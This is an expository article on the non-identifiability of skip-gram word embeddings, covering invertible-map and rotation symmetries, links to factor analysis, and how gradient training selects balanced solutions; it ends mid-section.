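# Why skip-gram word embeddings are not uniquely identified, and what their coordinates can and cannot tell a reader

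## What does the skip-gram model learn, and what would make its vectors identified?

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, or vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, so that a computer can treat the word as a point in space. Words that people use in similar ways should end up close together. Skip-gram, one of the best-known methods for producing these vectors, came out of Google in 2013 with a program called word2vec. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) set out the version that became popular in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Its vectors support a kind of arithmetic. If you take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain" and add "France", the nearest word vector is "Paris". Engineers used the vectors in other language software, and more recently social scientists have used them as evidence about language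 and culture. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, give this use in social science as a reason to ask how certain the numbers are.

Skip-gram training could have returned very different vectors that fit the text exactly as well, so anyone interpreting the vectors needs to know which of their features the text determined. A claim that depends on the other features, such as "coordinate 17 measures politeness", applies only to one training run.

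### Windows, pairs and two vectors per word

Skip-gram learns from pairs of words that occur near each other. It takes each word in a text as the centre word and pairs it with every word in its context window, which extends up to m places to the left and right. With m = 2, the sentence "the old dog chased a cat" pairs the centre word "dog" with "the", "old", "chased" and "a". The pairs do not record order or distance. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) reports that the word2vec code draws the actual window size at random between 1 and m for each centre word. The code also removes rare words, and many occurrences of very common ones, before it forms any pairs, so some windows include words more than m places away in the original text.

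Every word has two vectors. The model uses its word vector when the word is at the centre and its context vector when the word appears near another central word. (Mikolov and colleagues call these "input" and "output" vectors.) The word vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors are the rows of a matrix C, each with d columns. For the news corpus that Mikolov and colleagues used, with a vocabulary of 692,000 words and d = 300, the two matrices together hold about 415 million numbers.

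Goldberg and Levy remark that the literature doesn't explain why skip-gram gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and they offer a reason. The word "dog" hardly ever appears next to another "dog", so the model should give that pair a low score. The score is a dot product, computed by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. If "dog" had the same vector in both roles, its score with itself would be a sum of squares, which cannot go below zero.

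After training, practitioners usually keep the word vectors W and discard the context vectors C, which Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, describe as "typically not of main interest". The rationale is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Two centre words with the same neighbours must both score highly with the same context vectors, so we expect their word vectors to be similar. But keeping only W is partly habit, since the same reasoning applies to C. As Goldberg and Levy point out, contexts that share many words should also have similar vectors. They call the whole argument hand-wavy and reply "We don't really know" to the question of why the method produces good representations. Discarding C also loses information, because the text constrains dot products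 between word and context vectors, and nobody can recompute those from W alone.

### The two likelihoods

Mikolov and colleagues start from a model that predicts neighbours. For a text made of the words $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training maximises the average log probability

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{-m\le j\le m,\; j\neq 0}\log p(x_{t+j}\mid x_t), \qquad p(c\mid w)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}')}.$$

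Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the word vector of the centre word w, $\mathbf{c}$ is the context vector of the neighbour c, and the sum in the denominator runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.

That denominator is the trouble. It has one term per vocabulary word, typically between a hundred thousand and ten million of them, and every training step needs it. Mikolov and colleagues therefore swapped the prediction task for a yes-or-no question: did this pair come from the text, or did the program make it up? The model's probability of "yes" is $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each real pair the program draws k made-up contexts, the negative samples, and training maximises

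$$\log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{c_i\sim P_n}\big[\log\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over draws from the noise distribution $P_n$. Mikolov and colleagues had the best results when they drew each word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. They recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and say that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. The made-up pairs are essential because, as Goldberg and Levy show, training without them could set every dot product to about 40, which would give every pair a probability close to 1 of being genuine.

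This is skip-gram with negative sampling, or SGNS. Adding up the terms for the whole text gives a tidier form, which Yrjänäinen and colleagues use:

$$\sum_{w,c}\Big(n^{+}_{wc}\log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})+n^{-}_{wc}\log\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})\Big),$$

where $n^{+}_{wc}$ counts how often the pair occurs among the real pairs and $n^{-}_{wc}$ how often it occurs among the made-up ones. It is the log-likelihood of a logistic regression on the labels "real" and "made up". Goldberg and Levy are firm that SGNS optimises a different objective from the softmax, one related to how often w and c occur jointly and not to the probability of c given w. Mikolov and colleagues did not mind, since they wanted good vectors and had no use for the probabilities.

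In both formulas a coordinate of a vector never appears on its own. It enters only through a dot product between a word vector and a context vector, and those dot products are exactly the entries of the matrix $WC^{\top}$, with one row per word and one column per context. Any two settings of W and C with the same $WC^{\top}$ therefore have the same likelihood on every possible text. (The softmax has some extra slack. Add one fixed vector to all the context vectors and the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, which cancels. SGNS has no such cancellation.)

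### What value each dot product should take

So what should the entries of $WC^{\top}$ be? Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, answered this for SGNS in 2014. (They are the same two researchers, with the names the other way round.) Suppose d is large enough for every dot product to take its own value regardless of the others. Then one can maximise the objective pair by pair. Write x for $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs that contain each word in its role, and |D| for the total number of pairs. If the program draws negative samples in proportion to plain word frequency, the part of the objective that involves x is

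$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x).$$

Set the derivative to zero, use the fact that $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^{x}$, and the best value is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If a corpus of a million pairs has "snow" as the centre word in 1,000 and "cold" as the context word in 2,000, we would expect them to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With k = 5, the best dot product is then log 4, or about 1.4.

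Trained vectors only approximate this result. Most pairs of words never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity, which the dot product of finite vectors cannot equal. With a few hundred dimensions, the dot products also cannot vary independently. Training therefore fits the frequent pairs most closely, because they have the most weight in the objective. Levy and Goldberg measured the gap on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. At k = 1, the SGNS objective was 31.4 per cent away from its optimum with 100 dimensions and 7.4 per cent away with 1,000. A closer fit did not guarantee better vectors. A sparse table of the positive PMI values came within a ten-thousandth of a per cent of the optimum but solved 44.5 per cent of a set of grammatical analogies, compared with 59 per cent for 1,000-dimensional SGNS vectors.

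The formula constrains only the product $WC^{\top}$, which does not uniquely determine W and C. Similarly, if two numbers multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

### Rotations, invertible maps and cosines

We can picture the word vectors as arrows drawn from a single point on a rubber sheet laid over graph paper, where an arrow's coordinates are the position of its tip on the grid. Turning the sheet about that point changes the coordinates but keeps the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. This is a rotation, represented by a d by d matrix Q with $Q^{\top}Q=I$, where I is the identity matrix. Flipping the sheet over, a reflection, also counts as a rotation here. Stretching the sheet in one direction changes lengths and angles too, but squeezing it back undoes the change. Any linear change that can be undone is an invertible map, represented by a d by d matrix A that has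 an inverse. Every rotation is an invertible map, but most invertible maps are not rotations.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two words are, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating all the word vectors doesn't change it, but other invertible maps can change it greatly. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives a toy example in which two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Multiplying by the invertible matrix with rows (¾, ½) and (½, ¼) moves them to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Their cosine is now about 0.99, so two words that seemed unrelated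 look like near-synonyms. The SGNS objective stays the same, provided the context vectors undergo the compensating change.

### Identified up to what?

Skip-gram's vectors lack what statisticians call identification. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines two settings of a model as equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observable data, and a parameter as identified if it has the same value in all equivalent settings. The definition assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot make an unidentified parameter identified. The paper calls whatever the distribution does not imply "not a possible object of statistical inference". For embeddings, W and C are identified if no other pair of matrices gives the same likelihood for every possible dataset. Otherwise, they may still be identified up to some class of transformations,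 meaning that only those transformations leave the likelihood unchanged. Three cases matter for skip-gram.

| W and C are identified | Other solutions with the same likelihood | Free dimensions when d = 300 | What the likelihood settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniquely | none | 0 | every coordinate |
| up to rotation | WQ and CQ, for any rotation Q | 44,850 | lengths, angles and cosines, but no coordinates |
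| up to any invertible map | WA and C times the inverse transpose of A, for any invertible A | 90,000 | word-context dot products, and exact linear relations among word vectors |

Ordinary SGNS is identified only up to an invertible map, as Yrjänäinen and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both show with a line of algebra. Mu and colleagues argue that a good embedding model should be identified up to rotation, because the lengths and inner products of word vectors carry most of the linguistic content. However, Koopmans and Reiersol thought it dishonest to choose a model's assumptions merely because they make the interesting parameters identifiable.

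Psychologists ran into this problem eighty years before word2vec's users did. In factor analysis, a researcher tries to explain the correlations among many test scores or personality ratings with a few hidden factors. L. L. Thurstone had 1,300 people describe someone they knew by choosing from a list of sixty adjectives, and found that five factors accounted for the correlations. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he pictured the traits as points on the surface of a ball, placed so that the cosine of the angle between two points matched the correlation between the two traits. The correlations don't determine where to put the axes through the ball, so he concluded that the components along those axes were to that extent arbitrary, "without fundamental psychological significance". He advised looking instead at clusters of points, such as friendly, congenial, broad-minded, generous and cheerful,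 because the relations between clusters stay the same however one turns the axes.

Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, later showed that multiplying the table of factor loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor) by any invertible matrix leaves the observable data unchanged, as long as the factors are adjusted to match. If the researcher requires the factors to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, the matrix can only be a rotation, and psychologists devised rules such as varimax for choosing one.

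Thurstone's advice does not apply directly to skip-gram. His correlations between traits were data, so the angles on his ball were fixed before anyone chose an axis. Skip-gram's data constrain the products between word vectors and context vectors, but not the angles between word vectors. Reading the clusters is therefore safe only once something limits the allowed transformations of the vectors to rotations.

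## Why do many sets of vectors reach the same likelihood?

Pairs of matrices with the same product $WC^{\top}$ have the same likelihood, and such pairs are easy to make. Pick any invertible d by d matrix A, multiply W by A, and multiply C by $A^{-\top}$, which is the inverse of A, transposed. The new product is

$$(WA)(CA^{-\top})^{\top}=W\,A\,A^{-1}\,C^{\top}=WC^{\top}.$$

Transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, and transposing $A^{-\top}$ gives back the plain inverse, which cancels A. The same cancellation happens for each pair of vectors. Written as columns, the word vector $\mathbf{w}$ becomes $A^{\top}\mathbf{w}$ and the context vector $\mathbf{c}$ becomes $A^{-1}\mathbf{c}$, so their dot product is

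$$(A^{\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}(A^{-1}\mathbf{c})=\mathbf{w}^{\top}A\,A^{-1}\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}.$$

Mu and colleagues carry this through the SGNS objective: none of its terms changes, so neither does their sum.

The argument doesn't depend on the training text or on how good W and C are. The random vectors at the start of training have as many equivalents as the trained ones, and a larger corpus doesn't reduce the number.

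A rotation Q satisfies $Q^{\top}Q=I$, so its inverse is its transpose and $Q^{-\top}=Q$. The recipe therefore rotates both sets of vectors together, into WQ and CQ. Rotating W alone would give the product $WQC^{\top}$, which equals $WC^{\top}$ only if $W(Q-I)C^{\top}=0$. If the columns of W are linearly independent (none of them is a linear combination of the others) and so are those of C, we can cancel both matrices, which leaves Q = I, or no rotation.

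Changing one dot product changes the likelihood of some dataset. If a dataset consists of a single real pair, its likelihood is $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$, and σ gives a different value for each input. Two sets of SGNS vectors therefore have the same likelihood for every dataset exactly when their dot products agree. Yrjänäinen and colleagues use this fact in their proofs.

### Nothing else leaves the product unchanged

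Could a change that no matrix A describes also preserve the product? Suppose that W, C, W′ and C′ all have d columns, that $WC^{\top}=W'C'^{\top}$, and that this product has rank d, meaning that it has d linearly independent columns and no more. All four matrices must then have linearly independent columns, because a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors.

Since the columns of C are independent, the d by d matrix $C^{\top}C$ has an inverse. Multiply both sides of the equation on the right by $C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}$. On the left everything but W cancels, and we get

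$$W=W'B,\qquad B=C'^{\top}C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}.$$

B must be invertible, because if it sent some non-zero vector to zero, W would too, and W's columns would not be independent. If A is the inverse of B, then W′ = WA. Substituting this into the original equation gives $WC^{\top}=WAC'^{\top}$. We can cancel W because its columns are independent, which leaves $C^{\top}=AC'^{\top}$, or C′ = $CA^{-\top}$, the recipe we started with. A is also unique, because WA = WA₂ would mean W(A − A₂) = 0 and hence A = A₂.

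The rank condition matters because if a column of W were all zeros, the matching column of C could take any values without changing any dot product. A trained model with many thousands of words and a few hundred columns is very unlikely to violate the condition, since one column would have to be an exact linear combination of the others.

Counting parameters leads to the same answer. In *Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling*, Fonarev, Hrinchuk and colleagues (2017) separate the problem of finding a good product from that of splitting it into W and C. With n words and m contexts, the two matrices hold (n + m)d numbers, but a product of rank d has only (n + m − d)d degrees of freedom. The difference is d², the number of entries in A. For the news corpus that Mikolov and colleagues used, this is 90,000 out of some 415 million numbers, or about 0.02 per cent, but changing A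 can change all 415 million.

### Three words and two contexts

The toy example of Mu and colleagues has a third word with the vector (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two. If we add two contexts to the example, a at (2, 1) and b at (−1, 1), we can compare the dot products before and after each kind of change.

| | Original | Words and contexts rotated by 45° | Words times A, contexts times $A^{-\top}$ |
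|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Word 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Word 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Context a | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (0, 4) |
| Context b | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (12, −20) |
| Word 1 · context a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 1 · context b | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Word 2 · context a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of words 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

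The rotation changes every coordinate of every word but none of the angles between them. Words 1 and 2 are still at right angles, and word 3 is still at 45 degrees to each of them. The dot product of word 1 and context a is still 2, but it was 2 + 0 and is now 0.5 + 1.5.

If we had rotated only the word vectors, the dot product of word 2 and context a would have dropped from 1 to −0.71, and the model's probability that this pair came from the text would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.33. So anyone who rotates W has to rotate C too to keep the model's probabilities the same.

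For the last column, Mu and colleagues use a matrix with one adjustable number ε:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\varepsilon & \tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \tfrac12-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix},\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac14 .$$

The compensating matrix $A^{-\top}$ then has the rows (−4, 8) and (8, −12), and it moves context b to (12, −20). The dot product of context b with word 1 is 0.75 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −1, the same as before. But the angle between words 1 and 2 shrinks from 90 degrees to about 7, and the angle between the contexts grows from 108 degrees to 149.

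We can make ε as small as we like. With ε = 0.01, the first two words are about a hundredth of a degree apart, and the entries of the compensating matrix are around 5,000 in size. The likelihood is still exactly the same, although a penalty on large weights would rule out such a solution.

Word 3 is the midpoint of words 1 and 2 in all three columns of the table. Every choice of A preserves midpoints and all other exact linear relations between word vectors.

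### Counting the freedom

Each entry of an invertible d × d matrix can change slightly, independently of the others, and the matrix remains invertible. The solutions that share one product therefore form a set with d² dimensions, or 90,000 when d = 300. Carrington and colleagues classify these dimensions by how they affect cosines.

| Kind of change | Dimensions | d = 2 | d = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
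| Rotation | d(d − 1)/2 | 1 | 44,850 |
| Overall scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion of angles | d(d + 1)/2 − 1 | 2 | 45,149 |
| All invertible maps | d² | 4 | 90,000 |

The rotation matrix Q has 90,000 entries. Each of its 300 columns must have length 1, and each of the 44,850 pairs of columns must be perpendicular. These 45,150 equations leave 44,850 free dimensions, one for each coordinate plane in which the vectors can turn. Reflections add a second, mirror-image copy of the set but no dimensions. Changing the overall scale, for example by doubling all the word vectors and halving all the context vectors, changes lengths but not angles.

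Carrington and colleagues describe what remains using a standard result of linear algebra, that every invertible matrix splits in exactly one way into a rotation and a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. The triangular matrix has 300 diagonal entries, which stretch or shrink the space along the axes, and 44,850 entries off the diagonal, which slant it. Removing the overall scale leaves 45,149 dimensions. So slightly more than half of the freedom changes the angles between word vectors, and therefore any test score that depends on cosines.

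The dot products between word vectors are the entries of $WAA^{\top}W^{\top}$, so the vectors' lengths and angles depend on A only through the symmetric matrix $AA^{\top}$. When A is a rotation, $AA^{\top}$ is the identity, so the lengths and angles don't change. This also explains the count, since a symmetric 300 by 300 matrix has 45,150 free entries.

### The softmax, GloVe and latent semantic analysis

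Skip-gram with the full softmax has all of this freedom, and adding one fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to every context vector also leaves its likelihood unchanged. The addition changes all of the word w's scores by the same amount, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, which cancels in the softmax.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests the combined symmetry numerically on random vectors with 32 dimensions, using ten possible outputs and 1,000 inputs. Across 100 different combinations of an invertible matrix and a shift, no output probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

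The softmax allows some further freedom. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that two lists of scores give the same softmax probabilities only if they differ by one common constant. Each word could in principle have its own constant, but the new table of scores must still have rank d, which normally forces the constants to take the form $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ for a single vector $\mathbf{v}$. The exception is when all context vectors have the same non-zero component along some direction, because each word vector can then move along that direction by any amount. Outside this special case, the softmax has d² + d free dimensions, or 90,300 when d = 300. The extra 300 are easy to remove. For example, *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), which studies classifiers that end in a softmax, assumes that the output vectors average to zero.

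SGNS lacks this extra freedom because it compares each dot product with a fixed threshold instead of with the other dot products. A dot product of zero always gives a probability of one half. In the three-word example, adding (1, 0) to both contexts raises the dot products of word 1 from 2 and −1 to 3 and 0. The softmax probability of context a stays at 0.95, but the SGNS probabilities rise from 0.88 to 0.95 for context a and from 0.27 to 0.5 for context b.

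The symmetry under A is much more widespread. Preston, Carrington and Bharath (2019), in *Non-identifiability of word embeddings, and connections to shape analysis*, write the objectives of three models side by side. Latent semantic analysis, an older method, finds the product $WC^{\top}$ that is closest to a table of word counts in squared error. GloVe, which came out of Stanford in 2014, also uses squared error, but it fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts and gives the pairs different weights. In both, as in SGNS, the vectors appear only in dot products between one set and the other, so the same line of algebra applies. Mu and colleagues add CBOW, the sister model of skip-gram in word2vec, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. (Averaging is linear, so A passes straight through it.)

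Preston and colleagues leave out GloVe's bias terms. The full model adds one number for each word and one for each context to the dot product. A can still be applied when these biases are included, but they also allow another change, similar to the one the softmax allows. Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to every context vector and subtracting $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ from the bias of each word w leaves the model's sum unchanged.

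Some researchers had been using this freedom for years, apparently without thinking of it in these terms. Latent semantic analysis is usually solved by singular value decomposition, which writes the count table as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values that measure how much each column matters. After keeping the d largest singular values, one can include Σ entirely in the word vectors, entirely in the context vectors, or split it between them by raising it to an adjustable power. Several groups tuned that power to improve scores on word tests. Carrington and colleagues point out that every setting is an equally good solution of the original problem, and that tuning the power explores only a one-dimensional curve in the d²-dimensional set of such solutions. They find no clear reason to prefer that curve to any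 other.

### Does a single best product exist?

In latent semantic analysis, cutting off the singular value decomposition after d terms gives the best product of rank d, and this product is unique unless singular values are exactly tied. The choice of the matrix A is then the only freedom left. SGNS does not guarantee a unique best product.

When d is large enough for every dot product to take its own value, a pair that occurs in both the real and the made-up data has a single best dot product. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's real to its made-up occurrences, which is Levy and Goldberg's PMI − log k. A pair that never occurs in the text has no finite best value, because only its made-up term, a multiple of $\log\sigma(-x)$, remains in the objective. This term keeps rising towards zero, without reaching it, as the dot product x falls. Most pairs never occur in the text. In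 a 50-million-word sample of Wikipedia, Yrjänäinen and colleagues found that only about 0.25 per cent of possible word pairs occurred within five words of each other.

A small d limits the dot products, because moving a word vector to suit one context also changes its dot products with the others. This often keeps the solution finite but does not guarantee it. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (Gillis and Glineur, 2010) gives a two-by-two example for squared error with one missing entry. A rank-one product can come arbitrarily close to the three known entries but never match them exactly, and the missing entry grows without bound as the fit improves.

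A similar case exists for SGNS with d = 1, where each vector is a single number. Suppose that the data contain these labelled pairs:

| Pair | Real | Made up | Best dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1, context a | 3 | 1 | log 3 |
| Word 1, context b | 0 | 1 | −∞ |
| Word 2, context a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word 2, context b | 1 | 2 | −log 2 |

Let the one-dimensional vectors be 1 for word 1, a small positive number ε for word 2, log 3 for context a and −(log 2)/ε for context b. The dot products of word 1 with a and word 2 with b are then exactly right. As ε shrinks, the dot product of word 2 with a approaches 0, and that of word 1 with b goes to minus infinity. The likelihood approaches its upper limit, but no finite vectors reach it.

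Gillis and Glineur note that the squared-error problem always has a best solution if every entry has a positive weight. This guarantee doesn't carry over to SGNS, because there the positive weight on a never-observed pair pulls its dot product down. The same problem occurs in logistic principal component analysis, which fits a low-rank table of scores to yes-or-no data much as SGNS does. According to *Logistic principal component analysis via non-convex singular value thresholding* (2019), the standard version with an exact limit on the rank tends to overfit, and some of its estimates diverge towards infinity.

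Even where a finite maximum exists, it may have rivals. As a function of the product alone, the SGNS objective is concave, which means that it has no separate peaks. The limit on the rank spoils this. Average the two matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

each of rank one, and the result has rank two. So we cannot always travel in a straight line from one allowed product to a better one, and a training procedure that only ever climbs can get stuck.

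For squared error, every local optimum is also a global one if all entries have equal weight. Gillis and Glineur plot a three by three example with unequal weights that has four separate local optima at rank one. They also prove that with unequal weights, finding the best product, or even a sufficiently good approximation to it, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. SGNS also has unequal weights, because frequent pairs count for more, but the proof concerns squared error and the worst possible tables. It does not establish how many local optima SGNS has on ordinary text.

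Experiments show that ordinary training can stop a long way from the best product. Fonarev and colleagues trained on a sample of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 24,292 words and d = 100. The original word2vec program reached an objective of −1.68 billion, where higher is better. A singular value decomposition of the shifted positive PMI table, which isn't designed to maximise the SGNS objective, did slightly better at −1.65 billion. Their method, which searches over the product directly instead of treating W and C as separate unknowns, reached −1.44 billion. The gap was about as large with 500 dimensions. Word2vec's product was clearly not the best one, although this doesn't prove that training was stuck at a local optimum, since it may just have been slow.

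Two training runs can therefore produce different vectors because they found different products or because they split the same product differently. Preston and colleagues remark that people usually attribute these differences to local optima, when non-identifiability also contributes. Comparing the products rather than the vectors distinguishes the two cases.

Yrjänäinen and colleagues do this with a distance that averages the squared differences between two models' values of $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$ over all pairs and takes the square root. The distance is zero whenever two solutions differ only by A. They generated artificial data from known vectors, for vocabularies of 100 or 200 words and up to 20 dimensions, and then tried to recover the model. For most of their methods, four times as much data halved the error, which is the rate statisticians expect. The conditions were favourable,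 since the number of dimensions was correct and the prior discouraged very long vectors. Under such conditions, at least, the data determine the product, and the uncertainty that more data can't remove is about how to split it.

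## Which of the equally good solutions does training reach?

Every way of splitting a product $WC^{\top}$ into W and C has the same likelihood, so the split that training reaches must depend on the starting vectors and the rule that updates them.

The smallest case has one word, one context and d = 1, which leaves two numbers, w and c. Suppose their best dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, as it was for "snow" and "cold". Every point on the curve wc = 1.39 is equally good. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves both numbers a little in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. If it starts from w = 0.1 and c = 0, it stops with both numbers at about 1.18. If it starts from w = 3 and c = 0, it stops at w = 3.03 and c = 0.46. As long as the steps are tiny, w² − c² stays constant, at 0.01 in the first case and 9 in the second.

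### A difference that training leaves alone

The same thing happens with full matrices. Let G be the matrix of slopes, whose entry for a word and a context measures how fast the log-likelihood rises with their dot product x. For SGNS this entry is $n^{+}_{wc}\,\sigma(-x)-n^{-}_{wc}\,\sigma(x)$. Gradient flow is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, and by the chain rule it moves the two matrices according to

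$$\frac{dW}{dt}=GC,\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=G^{\top}W.$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W^{\top}W\big)=W^{\top}GC+C^{\top}G^{\top}W=\frac{d}{dt}\big(C^{\top}C\big).$$

$W^{\top}W$ and $C^{\top}C$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. The only property of SGNS we used is that its likelihood depends on $W$ and $C$ only through their product. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2021) uses the same law for networks that multiply their input by several matrices in a row. SGNS is a two-matrix case with a different loss.

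If both sets of vectors start close to zero, the difference starts close to zero and stays there while the vectors grow. Training then ends near a balanced solution, one with $W^{\top}W=C^{\top}C$. Only a rotation can turn one balanced solution into another with the same product. To see this, write S for the common value of $W^{\top}W$ and $C^{\top}C$, and suppose that applying A leaves the solution balanced:

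$$A^{\top}SA=A^{-1}SA^{-\top}.$$

Multiply by A on the left and $A^{\top}$ on the right, and write P for $AA^{\top}$. This gives PSP = S, and therefore

$$\big(S^{1/2}PS^{1/2}\big)^2=S^{1/2}\,PSP\,S^{1/2}=S^2.$$

A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so $S^{1/2}PS^{1/2}=S$. Therefore $P$ is the identity and $A$ is a rotation. The conserved difference is a symmetric matrix, so it has as many free entries as the part of the freedom in $A$ that changes lengths and angles.

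The conservation law holds only when both matrices learn at the same rate. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) analyze unequal rates in a small linear network, and the same algebra applies here. If the word vectors have learning rate $\eta_W$ and the context vectors $\eta_C$, the conserved quantity is $\eta_C W^{\top}W-\eta_W C^{\top}C$. If the word vectors learn four times as fast, training from a small initialization ends near $W^{\top}W=4\,C^{\top}C$, with the word vectors stretched twice as much as the context vectors in every direction. This changes the overall scale of $W$ but not the cosines between word vectors.

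### Where word2vec starts

Word2vec does start small, though not quite balanced. SNAP's *word2vec.cpp* (2018), a version of the program adapted for Stanford's network-analysis library, draws every coordinate of every word vector uniformly between −1/(2d) and 1/(2d) and sets every context vector to zero. *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong* (2019) quotes the corresponding lines of the original program, which do the same. (Zeros for both would not work. Each vector's gradient is a combination of vectors of the other kind, so nothing would ever move.)

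Since C starts at zero, the conserved difference is just the starting value of $W^{\top}W$. A number drawn uniformly from that range has an average square of 1/(12d²). With 100,000 words and d = 300, each diagonal entry is therefore about

$$\frac{100{,}000}{12\times 300^2}\approx 0.093.$$

The off-diagonal entries are sums of products that mostly cancel, so they are typically around 0.0003. The starting imbalance is therefore close to 0.093 times the identity matrix. Rotation leaves any multiple of the identity unchanged, and fixing the imbalance at such a multiple also leaves rotation as the only freedom in the solution.

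An imbalance of 0.093 matters only in directions where the product of the word and context matrices has a small singular value. In a direction with singular value s, the word and context matrices have strengths p and q, with pq = s and p² − q² = 0.093. If s = 0.01, the word side is more than nine times as strong as the context side. If s = 1, it is only 5 per cent stronger, and if s = 10, half a per cent. Real singular values should be far larger than 10. In a table of 100,000 by 100,000 dot products, each about 1 in size, the squared entries add up to ten billion, and spreading this over 300 singular values gives a typical value of about 5,800. Under gradient flow, word2vec should therefore end up almost perfectly balanced, except in any direction that training has barely changed.

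### Finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, on one pair at a time. For a single pair with slope g and learning rate η, the program adds ηg**c** to the word vector and ηg**w** to the context vector. Working out the squares, we find that the terms in η cancel and the conserved difference changes by

$$\eta^2g^2\big(\mathbf{c}\mathbf{c}^{\top}-\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\big).$$

The cancellation happens within each pair, so the random order of the pairs doesn't affect it. Two of the shortcuts in SNAP's code don't affect it either. The code lowers the learning rate during training and replaces the sigmoid with 0 or 1 when a dot product is large in magnitude, but the two vectors still get the same multiplier. Parallel threads can disrupt the cancellation because they update shared vectors at the same time. One thread can overwrite another's change to a word vector but leave the matching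 change to the context vector in place.

The term in η² remains. At a learning rate of 0.025, the factor η²g² is at most about 0.0006, and for a single pair the term pulls the lengths of its two vectors towards each other. But a large corpus supplies billions of pairs, and word2vec draws its negative contexts from a flattened frequency distribution, so the corrections need not average out. Nguegnang and colleagues prove that the imbalance stays within a chosen bound if the steps are small enough. Their proof assumes squared error and a gradient computed from all the data at every step, neither of which SGNS training uses.

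Anyone who has both trained matrices can check this for a particular model by comparing $W^{\top}W$ with $C^{\top}C$. The word vectors alone are not enough for this check.

### Strong directions come first

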